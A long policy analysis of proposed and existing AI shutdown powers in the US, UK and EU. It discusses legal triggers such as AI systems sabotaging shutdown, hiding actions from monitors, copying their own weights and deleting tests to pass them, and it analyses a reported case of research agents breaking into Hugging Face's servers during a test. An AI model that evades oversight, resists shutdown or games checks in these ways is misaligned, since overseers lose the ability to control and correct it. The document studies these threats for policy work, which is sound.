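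The secretary could close some of these gaps. The secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, considering factors such as the burden on small businesses, a system's military and cyber capabilities, and how its developer makes the weights available. The dollar figures are therefore starting points, which should help keep the law from becoming outdated. But the draft doesn't limit how far the secretary may change the definitions, so one official would decide much of what the law covers.

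The definition doesn't require a company to have trained the model. A cloud provider that earned $500 million by hosting another developer's model would seem to qualify, and it would then need a way to shut down the copies on its own machines.

### What a company would have to be able to do

Another rule, also due within 90 days, would require each covered company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. The draft does not define "shut down", but the term can't mean deleting the model, because a company under an order would have to preserve the weights. A shutdown would therefore be reversible, at least technically.

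The draft's list omits training, so a company could comply with every item and still have no quick way to stop a training run. The secretary might read "shut down such technology" as covering training, but a company could argue that Congress mentioned inference and user access but not training.

Rep. Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), said the bill would require companies to be able to throttle (slow down) a system as well as suspend or stop it. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* gave the same impression. The draft is weaker, because the secretary would only have to "consider" requiring a graduated response, with steps such as cutting a model's computing power or disabling one capability. After considering these steps, the secretary could lawfully leave them out.

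Companies might also have to build the shutdown capability before the agency had published any advice on how to do it, because the binding rule would be due after 90 days and the agency's voluntary standards for shutting down a model after 180. The draft does not require anyone to test the capability, although the secretary's rule could.

### When officials could give an order

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

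- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

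Examples of the last kind include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission.

The bill's supporters give different accounts of when the government could use this power. In statements Rep. Lieu's office published, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wrote that it could order a shutdown "when a serious incident occurs". The draft matches Steinhauser's description. The phrase "credible risk" appears only in the passage about graduated measures that companies might have to build.

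An order could still come in time, because three of the four kinds of incident require no injury or damage. If a company's monitors caught an agent hiding its actions, the secretary could step in before the agent hurt anyone. The bill is much less useful against a danger that appears before any misbehaviour. If a test showed that a model on public sale could help a novice make a biological weapon, the secretary would have to wait, because the model would have done nothing its developer did not intend.

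The definition of loss of control is very broad. If a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a bug and the agent deletes the test that detects it, the agent has pursued a goal that nobody intended. Read literally, the definition covers this incident, and the company would have to report it to the department within 15 days of learning of it. Companies would either send the department large numbers of trivial reports or adopt a narrower definition than the one Congress wrote. A secretary who wanted to issue an order for political reasons could also nearly always find an incident to justify it.

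The main limit on an order is that it must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". If an agent exceeded its permissions for one customer, a proportionate order might suspend that customer's use, while a system that was copying its weights to outside machines might justify a complete shutdown. The test leaves out the harm an order could cause to people who depend on the model. The draft mentions the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure only as something to consider when writing the rule on capabilities. A hospital that lost a tool in a shutdown would therefore depend on the secretary or a court interpreting "proportionate" to include its interests.

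### Applying the bill to the Hugging Face incident

Rep. Lieu's office claimed that the bill addresses the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered entity because of the products it already sells. It is less clear whether the bill would cover the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had not released it. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. Under a broader reading, a company that qualifies through one product would need a shutdown capability for every "covered technology of such covered entity", released or not. The broader reading fits those words slightly better, but a company could reasonably argue for the narrower one.

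A more serious obstacle is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense because companies would have a reason to stop looking for dangerous behavior in tests if each finding were an incident that could lead to a shutdown. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, one of the bill's supporters, noted that models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers.

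Still, the agents went outside the test. The draft defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and the government could argue that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could reply that the draft leaves "other structured testing" undefined and that the agents were still trying to pass the test when they broke in. The government has the better argument, because the exclusion is meant to protect experiments that endanger nobody else. But a shutdown power shouldn't depend on winning that argument, so Congress could add that any unauthorised access to an outsider's systems counts as an incident, even if it happens during a test.

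Even with that change, an order would have come too late to prevent the break-in. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own tests until 20 July, a week after it ended, so its report to the department would have been due on 4 August. An order might still have helped to preserve evidence or keep the tests closed until an outsider had checked the repairs.

The reporting duty could have made a bigger difference. If the exclusion had not applied and the warning signs one OpenAI team saw in late May had counted as the company's knowledge, a report would have been due by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack. Officials might still have missed the report's significance.

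The draft excludes testing but not training. If an agent left its environment during a training run, as California alleges happened at OpenAI on 20 September, the exclusion would probably not apply. The secretary might then have the power to order a halt even though the company had no specific duty to be able to stop training.

Lieu's office also claimed that the bill addresses the case of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose hacking abilities had led the Commerce Department to use an export law against them. That claim is harder to defend because a dangerous ability is not a covered incident under the draft. Homeland security officials could have acted only if one of the models had also misbehaved or caused serious damage.

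### Challenging an order

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". The agency would then verify compliance through an audit, remote data or an inspection, and the secretary would report to Congress. The draft sets no deadline for the report and no expiry date for the order.

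The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order. The secretary would then have five days to decide, after which an unanswered request would count as refused.

Within 60 days of the order, the company could also ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia to review it. The draft does not require the company to wait for the secretary's answer first, or prevent the court from suspending the order while it considers the case. A quick application to the court would probably be a large company's best defence, since the petition is reviewed by the same secretary who gave the order.

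Holding the review after the shutdown makes sense in a real emergency, when damage could continue during a week of argument. But a mistaken shutdown would be expensive, and the draft offers no compensation.

### What the fines would mean to a large company

The secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. These maximums are fixed amounts, so they would burden a small company more than a large one.

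Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The figure comes from one unnamed source, and no auditor has confirmed it. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $178 million a day, and the bill's $20 million fine would be about 11% of that. A company at the bill's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue earns about $1.37 million a day, so the same fine is more than 14 times its daily revenue.

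| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | $2 million fine as share of daily revenue | $20 million fine as share of daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.37 million | 146% | 1,460% |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 10% | 100% |
| $65 billion | $178 million | 1.1% | 11% |

For the smallest covered company, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue. The secretary would have to consider factors such as culpability, past violations and good faith before setting a fine, but the draft does not list the company's size or ability to pay among them.

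The larger company might lose less money by defying an order than by obeying it. If the secretary ordered it to shut down everything it sold, it would lose $178 million a day in revenue but save the cost of running the models. If it normally kept more than about 11 cents of each dollar of revenue after those costs, obeying would cost it more than the maximum fine. If the order covered only one model that brought in a tenth of its revenue, or $17.8 million a day, obeying would be cheaper than paying that fine, whatever the model cost to run.

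The department could refer a violation to the attorney general, who could ask a court to order compliance. Executives who defied the court would risk punishment for contempt. A public refusal to stop a dangerous model would also frighten customers. These pressures would probably matter more than the fine to a company of Anthropic's size. If Congress wanted the fine itself to deter such a company, it could set the maximum as a share of revenue.

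The draft also contains an exception that could weaken the duty to keep a working shutdown mechanism. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, the exception could excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency, as long as the company repaired it in that time, though Congress may have had paperwork errors in mind.

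### Kennedy's bill and a proposed ban on superintelligence

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. According to Anews, he summarised it as requiring a kill switch in any advanced AI model on sale in the United States. The company would decide when to use the switch, so the bill would give officials no shutdown power that they could abuse.

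On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He warned that an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medicine, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He told reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry on the Senate floor in one day, as Fox News reported in *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026). He wanted hearings first and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI.

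Paul was right about the procedure, because a hearing might catch details of H.R. 9917 such as the missing mention of training and the 30-day exception. His worry about doctors is a good reason to define the covered systems carefully, but a weaker reason to have no law. A clinic with a prescription tool would have no duty under H.R. 9917 because its revenue would be far below the threshold, though it could still lose the tool if the underlying model were shut down.

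Kennedy rejected the committee as a further delay. In The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'*, he called his bill imperfect but necessary, because he thought lawmakers would otherwise never act. He had some grounds for thinking so, since Congress had added no safeguards in the three years after Chuck Schumer, who then led the Senate, met technology executives to plan AI legislation.

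The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would permanently prohibit systems that can outperform people at most intellectual tasks. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a new federal department would approve advanced models before release and could order dangerous ones removed from the internet or made inoperative. The department could act without the kind of incident H.R. 9917 requires. Some decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which would deter an executive at a rich company more than a penalty of $20 million a day.

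### Shutdown in California and New York law

California's legislature passed an earlier bill with a shutdown duty, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as some expensive modified versions. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly.

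SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives (modified or fine-tuned versions) that the developer controlled. Limiting the duty to models under the developer's control protected developers of open-weight models, who cannot stop copies on other people's machines. Each developer would also have had to describe in advance the conditions under which it would shut a model down, taking into account any disruption a shutdown might cause to critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off a customer's training or use of a model.

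This definition was better than the one in the federal draft. It expressly included training, and it did not depend on revenue or on whether anyone outside the company could use the model, so it would have covered an unreleased research model that passed the size threshold. But SB 1047 gave officials no emergency power to order a shutdown. The state's attorney general would have had to go to court.

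Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. One could object to H.R. 9917 on the same grounds. The objection is stronger against a complete safety law than against a shutdown duty, because a shutdown duty on the largest models doesn't prevent legislators from adding other rules for smaller ones.

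California's SB-53, which Newsom signed a year later, does not require developers to keep a shutdown capability. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer's published safety framework must explain how the developer will respond to such incidents. A promise in the framework to shut down a model under certain conditions would be enforceable, but the law doesn't require one.

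New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also does not require a shutdown capability. It requires developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

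These reporting laws could help officials learn of a danger sooner, particularly in New York, where the deadline is much shorter than the federal draft's 15 days. But either state would still need a court order to stop a model.

### The dispute over overriding state law

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which is called preemption. The main dispute is over whether a federal AI law should let states impose stricter requirements. The draft of H.R. 9917 has no general preemption clause. It would exempt companies' filings from state open-records laws, but a state could still impose its own shutdown duty as long as companies could obey both it and the federal law.

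The dispute centres on the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced as a broader bill on the oversight of frontier models. According to Broadband Breakfast, the original version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include shutdown, so states might still be able to require it. However, a company would surely argue that a shutdown rule with reporting duties attached was a transparency rule.

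Trahan has since changed her position. The proposal she summarized on 19 November would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. At the start of December she was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

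Lieu accepts that federal rules may replace state ones once Congress sets a reasonable standard, but he told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a federal ceiling. According to Sen. Murphy's office, he was also a House sponsor of the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal President Trump's executive order against state AI regulation.

The argument for a single national shutdown rule is fairly strong. A company runs the same model for customers in every state, and 50 different specifications for the shutdown mechanism would add little safety. The argument is much weaker while no federal shutdown duty exists, because federal preemption would then block state rules and put nothing in their place.

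### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of the federal bills had become law by 4 December, and H.R. 9917 was still in committee on 26 November. PolicyRisk's 23 October copy of the bill lists 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill doesn't pass by then, he will have to introduce it again.

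His position will be stronger in the new Congress. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, and their party won both chambers in the midterm elections. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Moran will help lead a new cross-party caucus on AI safety.

A majority is not enough to pass most bills, because they need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. The Democrats would need at least four Republicans there. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. AP reported that Trump has resisted measures that might hold the industry back, and Kennedy said in September that his Republican colleagues did not want to do anything about AI. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell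 & Moring saw openings for bipartisan legislation but thought divided government made its scope and timing uncertain.

The public seems more willing. Lieu's office cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Few people would oppose an off switch in the abstract, so the poll is weak evidence of support for any particular bill. Legislators from both parties have also endorsed the general idea, but on 4 December AP found no consensus on which proposals should go into a final bill or whether it should override state law.

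## Powers to stop AI systems outside the United States

British MPs proposed a shutdown power at least seven weeks before the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress, but the British government has refused to support the MPs' proposal. The European Union already has legal powers to take an AI system off the market, though they work more like a product recall than an emergency stop.

### The British amendments

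Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to add the power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update Britain's rules on protecting the computer systems behind essential services. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, describes working with him on the amendment, new clause 12, in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. By 3 June 2026 it had 11 other supporters, two of them Conservatives, according to UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026). MPs debated the clause along with many others on 16 June, in a sitting transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill went to the House of Lords the next day without the clause.

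Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 26 August. Under both versions, Parliament would allow the Secretary of State, the senior minister responsible, to make regulations that could create "last-resort powers" to order a shutdown. Passing the clause would therefore not create these powers immediately, and a government that disliked the idea could choose not to make the regulations.

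### What would count as an emergency

A minister could order a shutdown only with reasonable grounds to believe that there was a security or operational compromise of a relevant computer system, that the use or operation of an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defines a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

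If an AI agent got into the control system of a regional electricity network, the minister could act before any outage, because a reasonable likelihood of disruption is enough. The clause covers both an agent acting on its own and one helping a criminal gang. The US bill, H.R. 9917, concentrates on systems that misbehave.

A minister could use the power only if a compromise already existed. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, argued that the power would also help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. The clause doesn't cover that case, because development alone compromises nothing. ControlAI also claims that the clause defines superintelligence, but the word appears only in a list of subjects for a six-monthly report to Parliament and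 doesn't affect when a minister could act.

The clause would probably not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which is not a British essential service. If the same agents had run in a British data centre and broken into a hospital's systems, Clement-Jones's version would have covered them, because it includes systems "operating from data centres". Sobel's version would not, because it covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, and OpenAI had not released its research model to anyone.

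A different problem with his version is that it would let the minister stop an individual AI system only if a company had deployed it on a substantial scale. For an unreleased model, the minister could close the whole data centre but could not order the milder step of stopping only the model.

The difference would matter to everyone else with machines in the building. Neither version requires the minister to prefer the narrower measure or to consider the harm a shutdown would do to bystanders, whereas the US draft at least requires an order to be proportionate. However, an order to close a data centre would stop training runs as well as inference, and the US draft's list of required shutdown capabilities does not include training.

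### Equipment, drills and penalties

If ministers created the power, their regulations would also have to require companies to prepare for its use. Data centre operators would need equipment to carry out a shutdown and a secure channel for receiving the order. They would also have to hold regular emergency exercises, which the US draft does not require. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. The clause does not specify who would decide whether those steps were adequate.

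Sobel placed these duties only on data centre operators. That was a weakness, because an operator that rents out space and electricity may not know which models its tenants run. It could cut the power to a room but might be unable to stop a single model. Clement-Jones extended the duties to AI providers, meaning companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale. These companies can usually stop their own software.

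Under Clement-Jones's version, failing to meet these duties would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Sobel's clause also created an offence but set no penalty. In both versions the offence concerns the preparations, so a company that installed the equipment and held every drill but then ignored a real order might not have committed it. Ministers could probably close this gap, because the list of duties they may impose is open-ended.

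The regulations could also let officials, or people they appoint, close premises and turn off systems if they reasonably believed that someone was committing the offence or was about to. H.R. 9917 is narrower because the company itself would always carry out the order.

### Going to the High Court

A company that lost money in a mistaken shutdown could ask the High Court for compensation, which the US draft does not offer. The court could also confirm, change or cancel the officials' requirements, or add its own.

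Under the text, officials would have to give written notice of action they had already taken, so a challenge would normally come after the shutdown. Computer Weekly described a stronger protection, reporting that operators would get as much notice as possible so that they could challenge the decision.

The right to go to court is also limited. In Sobel's clause, it applies only when officials use their enforcement powers, for example by closing premises. A company that obeyed the minister's order at once would have no express right to go to court under the clause, although it could still seek judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a minister's decision. In Clement-Jones's version, a new subsection on penalties shifted the numbering, so the right to notice now refers to the wrong powers. That error would be easy to correct, but protecting customers would take more thought. Neither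 version gives notice or an express right of challenge to a customer such as a hospital whose records were on the same machines.

### Acting before an incident

Clement-Jones proposed a second power for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The institute could set safety standards, inspect systems and their developers, and require a company to suspend or restrict a system that failed to meet the standards. It could use these powers when a frontier system's capabilities posed a material risk to the computer systems behind essential services.

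If a test showed that a model could break into most hospital networks, the institute could act before the model did so. Under H.R. 9917, by contrast, a dangerous capability alone is not enough for an order. The institute's power would also depend less on a minister's judgement in a crisis, because companies would know the standards in advance. But ministers would still have to define "frontier system" and set up an appeals procedure in later regulations.

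Baroness Kidron, who also supported the last-resort clause, proposed a stricter rule. Some AI products would need the institute's approval before release in Britain, and their makers would have to show that the products were "not capable" of crossing certain red lines, such as evading shutdown. Tests can hardly ever prove that a model lacks a capability, so her rule, read literally, might keep almost every advanced model off the British market.

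### Directions the bill already allows

A separate power in Part 4 of the bill might help in an emergency. It lets the Secretary of State direct a regulated organisation, or a whole class of them, in the interests of national security. A government speaker told Parliament, in a debate transcribed by Westminster Brief, that the current rules cover operators in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure. The bill would add data centres above a certain size.

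A minister might therefore be able to direct a hospital to disconnect an AI agent, or a data centre to isolate a customer. It is less clear whether a minister could direct a data centre to close altogether. Clement-Jones argued that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown".

It is also unclear whether ministers could direct an AI developer at all. Kidron proposed another amendment partly to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service includes AI models. If it doesn't, the government could order an organisation to stop using a dangerous model but could not order the developer to stop running it. That would still protect the hospital, but the model could go on to harm others.

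In August the government proposed extending its power of direction to suppliers. Lord Holmes, who follows AI legislation closely, said the changes would create a regime for high-risk vendors and could force companies to submit technology contracts for security clearance, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Such a regime might keep a risky product out of essential services, but it would be a slow way to deal with one already in use.

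### The British government's reply

The UK government rejected the last-resort power on 11 September. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), a spokesperson said "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and added that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Officials were considering more targeted measures.

The government's objection is a good reason to expect little from the power against foreign systems. A British minister could not stop a model running in Virginia, and much of the AI that Britain uses comes from American companies. But the objection is a weak argument against having the power at home, because the clause was meant for emergencies affecting British services, and closing a data centre in Britain would stop whatever was running there. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’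 with national security*, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, called the power a necessary safeguard but also wanted Britain to rely less on foreign technology, which would benefit his company.

The government chose to gather information instead. On 12 October it said it would consider strengthening the bill against AI risks and look at how organisations could report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a government clause from the same month that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

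The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) lists committee sittings in the Lords on 1 and 3 September. The bill returned to MPs in late November with a new Lords clause on AI agents, according to Miller's *Cyber security*. The clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

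In July 2026, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face, so better information could have been more useful than a shutdown power. But the new clause depends on someone recognising that an incident involved an AI agent. Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors its own agents, described one that tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems before other defences stopped it. Nothing was damaged, so the bill would let the company choose whether to report the incident.

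Britain's Department for Work and Pensions needed no new law to take some of its own services offline as a precaution after a cyberattack. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the attackers had probably used AI tools. It also reports that benefit payments continued and that there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. An attack like this would probably not have met the amendment's threshold of catastrophic risk.

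Burnham also promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement that would let people intervene when AI systems go wrong. This fits his government's argument that a national off switch can't control models in other countries, but it leaves Britain without a clear shutdown power during the negotiations.

Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, introduced in September and drafted by ControlAI, would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security because they can overpower or evade the human authorities responsible for it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would also monitor and restrict the resources needed to build them. Unlike new clause 12, it could therefore apply during development. But it is a private member's bill, and few of those become law without the government's help.

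### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has three provisions that people sometimes describe as an off switch. One gives the decision to the people using a system, another to a national regulator, and the third to the European Commission.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include those used to select job applicants or as safety components in the electricity supply. The overseers must be able, where appropriate, to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

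The words "safe state" matter because cutting the power is not always safe. If an AI system controls the cooling of a chemical reactor, a sudden stop might cause the accident it was meant to prevent. A safe stop might mean handing control to a simpler program or leaving the valves open.

Article 14 leaves the decision to stop a system to the person using it, who may be a factory supervisor or a bank employee, and gives no official the power to stop one. It covers the high-risk systems that companies build with a general-purpose model, but not the model itself.

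The duty has not yet taken effect. A 2026 amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### National regulators' power to withdraw a system

Article 79 gives power to market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check whether products on sale are safe. It has applied since 2 August 2026. If a regulator has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must first evaluate whether the system complies with the Act.

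If the system does not comply, the regulator orders the company to correct the fault, withdraw the system or recall it. Withdrawal prevents further supply. Recall can include disabling systems that customers already use, so recalling software may amount to switching it off. The regulator sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the regulator can ban or restrict the system, at first within its own country. Other governments and the Commission then have three months to object. If none does, the measure stands and regulators elsewhere in the Union must follow it.

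This procedure would suit a recruitment program that rejected disabled applicants, but it is too slow for an agent that is breaking into other companies' computers. Fifteen working days is three weeks, and the Hugging Face attack lasted three days. A regulator can set a shorter deadline, but it must still complete an evaluation first. It might also have to argue that a break-in at a company threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. That would be much easier if the agent had stolen personal data, since data protection is a fundamental right in EU law.

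The power is also weaker for now, because the amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems and regulators can't order a company to correct a breach of duties that don't yet apply. Until December 2027, they will mostly have to rely on other parts of the Act, such as its bans on certain practices and its transparency rules.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Article 93 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a shutdown power over frontier models. It lets the European Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office may first open a dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises the developer offers there legally binding.

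A developer that refuses the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $65 billion, the maximum would be $1.95 billion, equal to about 98 days of fines at the top rate in H.R. 9917. Unlike the fixed US amounts, the maximum European fine rises with the company's turnover. However, it is based on the previous year's turnover, which may be much lower than a fast-growing AI company's current income.

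The Act requires a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before the Commission can ask a developer to reduce that risk. The Commission doesn't have to meet this condition to ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which it can do "where necessary and appropriate". This gives the Commission a lot of freedom in an emergency, but also gives the developer good grounds to argue in court that the request was unnecessary.

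The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

The EU's AI Act shares one gap with Sobel's clause, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. The power in Article 93 probably would not have covered OpenAI's research model in July 2026, even if it had already applied.

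### The British and European powers compared

| Power | What it can stop | Who decides | Trigger | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK last-resort clause, Lords version (proposed) | A data centre or a widely deployed AI system | Secretary of State | An AI-related compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | No set period | High Court, with possible compensation |
| UK AI Security Institute clause (proposed) | The supply or deployment of a frontier system | AI Security Institute | Failure to meet safety standards, with a material risk to essential services | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |
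| EU Article 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | A high-risk system in use | The people overseeing it | Their own judgement | As fast as a safe stop allows | Not applicable |
| EU Article 79 (since August 2026) | The supply or use of an AI system | National regulator | A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and a breach of the Act | Evaluation, then up to 15 working days for the company to act | National courts |
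| EU Article 93 (since August 2026) | The supply or use of a general-purpose model in the EU | European Commission | "Where necessary and appropriate" | No set period | EU courts |

A European regulator has already used an older law to take a major chatbot offline in one country. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI complied by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, so the authority needed no special equipment to enforce the order. The model kept running in other countries, and Italians could still reach it with software that disguised their location. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks.

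## The 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, whereas Italy's 2023 order had cut off ChatGPT only in Italy. No US law had created a power to shut down AI systems, so the government used export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

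Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model. Within hours Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer, while its older models stayed in service.

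Two weeks of negotiations followed. On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for selected organisations. He lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

Stopping the models took an evening because Anthropic could disable them centrally, without any action by its customers, and chose to obey at once. Neither model was out of control. The case is strong evidence that a willing developer can quickly withdraw a model it hosts, but it does not show what would happen if a developer refused, a system resisted its operator, or someone else were running a stolen copy.

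### Why a partial ban became a worldwide withdrawal

The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign people and organisations, but not Americans. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules count as foreign anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful US resident, and any organisation incorporated outside the US. The ban therefore covered a Canadian visiting Boston and some of Anthropic's own staff.

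Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An internet address gives a rough location and a payment card gives a billing address, but neither establishes citizenship. Checking was even harder for business customers, because their software sends requests automatically and Anthropic may not know which employee, contractor or customer is behind each one.

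Even a very accurate check for foreign users would have left Anthropic with a legal risk that few company lawyers would have accepted on a Friday evening. If 100 million foreign users had tried to reach Fable 5 and the check had caught 99.9% of them, 100,000 would still have got through. The Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the export rules, allows a civil penalty of $300,000 or more for each violation, so the theoretical total would be at least $30 billion. Wilful violations can also lead to prison.

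Anthropic had less excuse for withdrawing Mythos 5 from everyone, because it had chosen the model's users itself and could have asked each organisation to keep foreign staff from using it. Reddie (2026) remarks in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Still, the order took effect immediately, so the company had no time to collect assurances.

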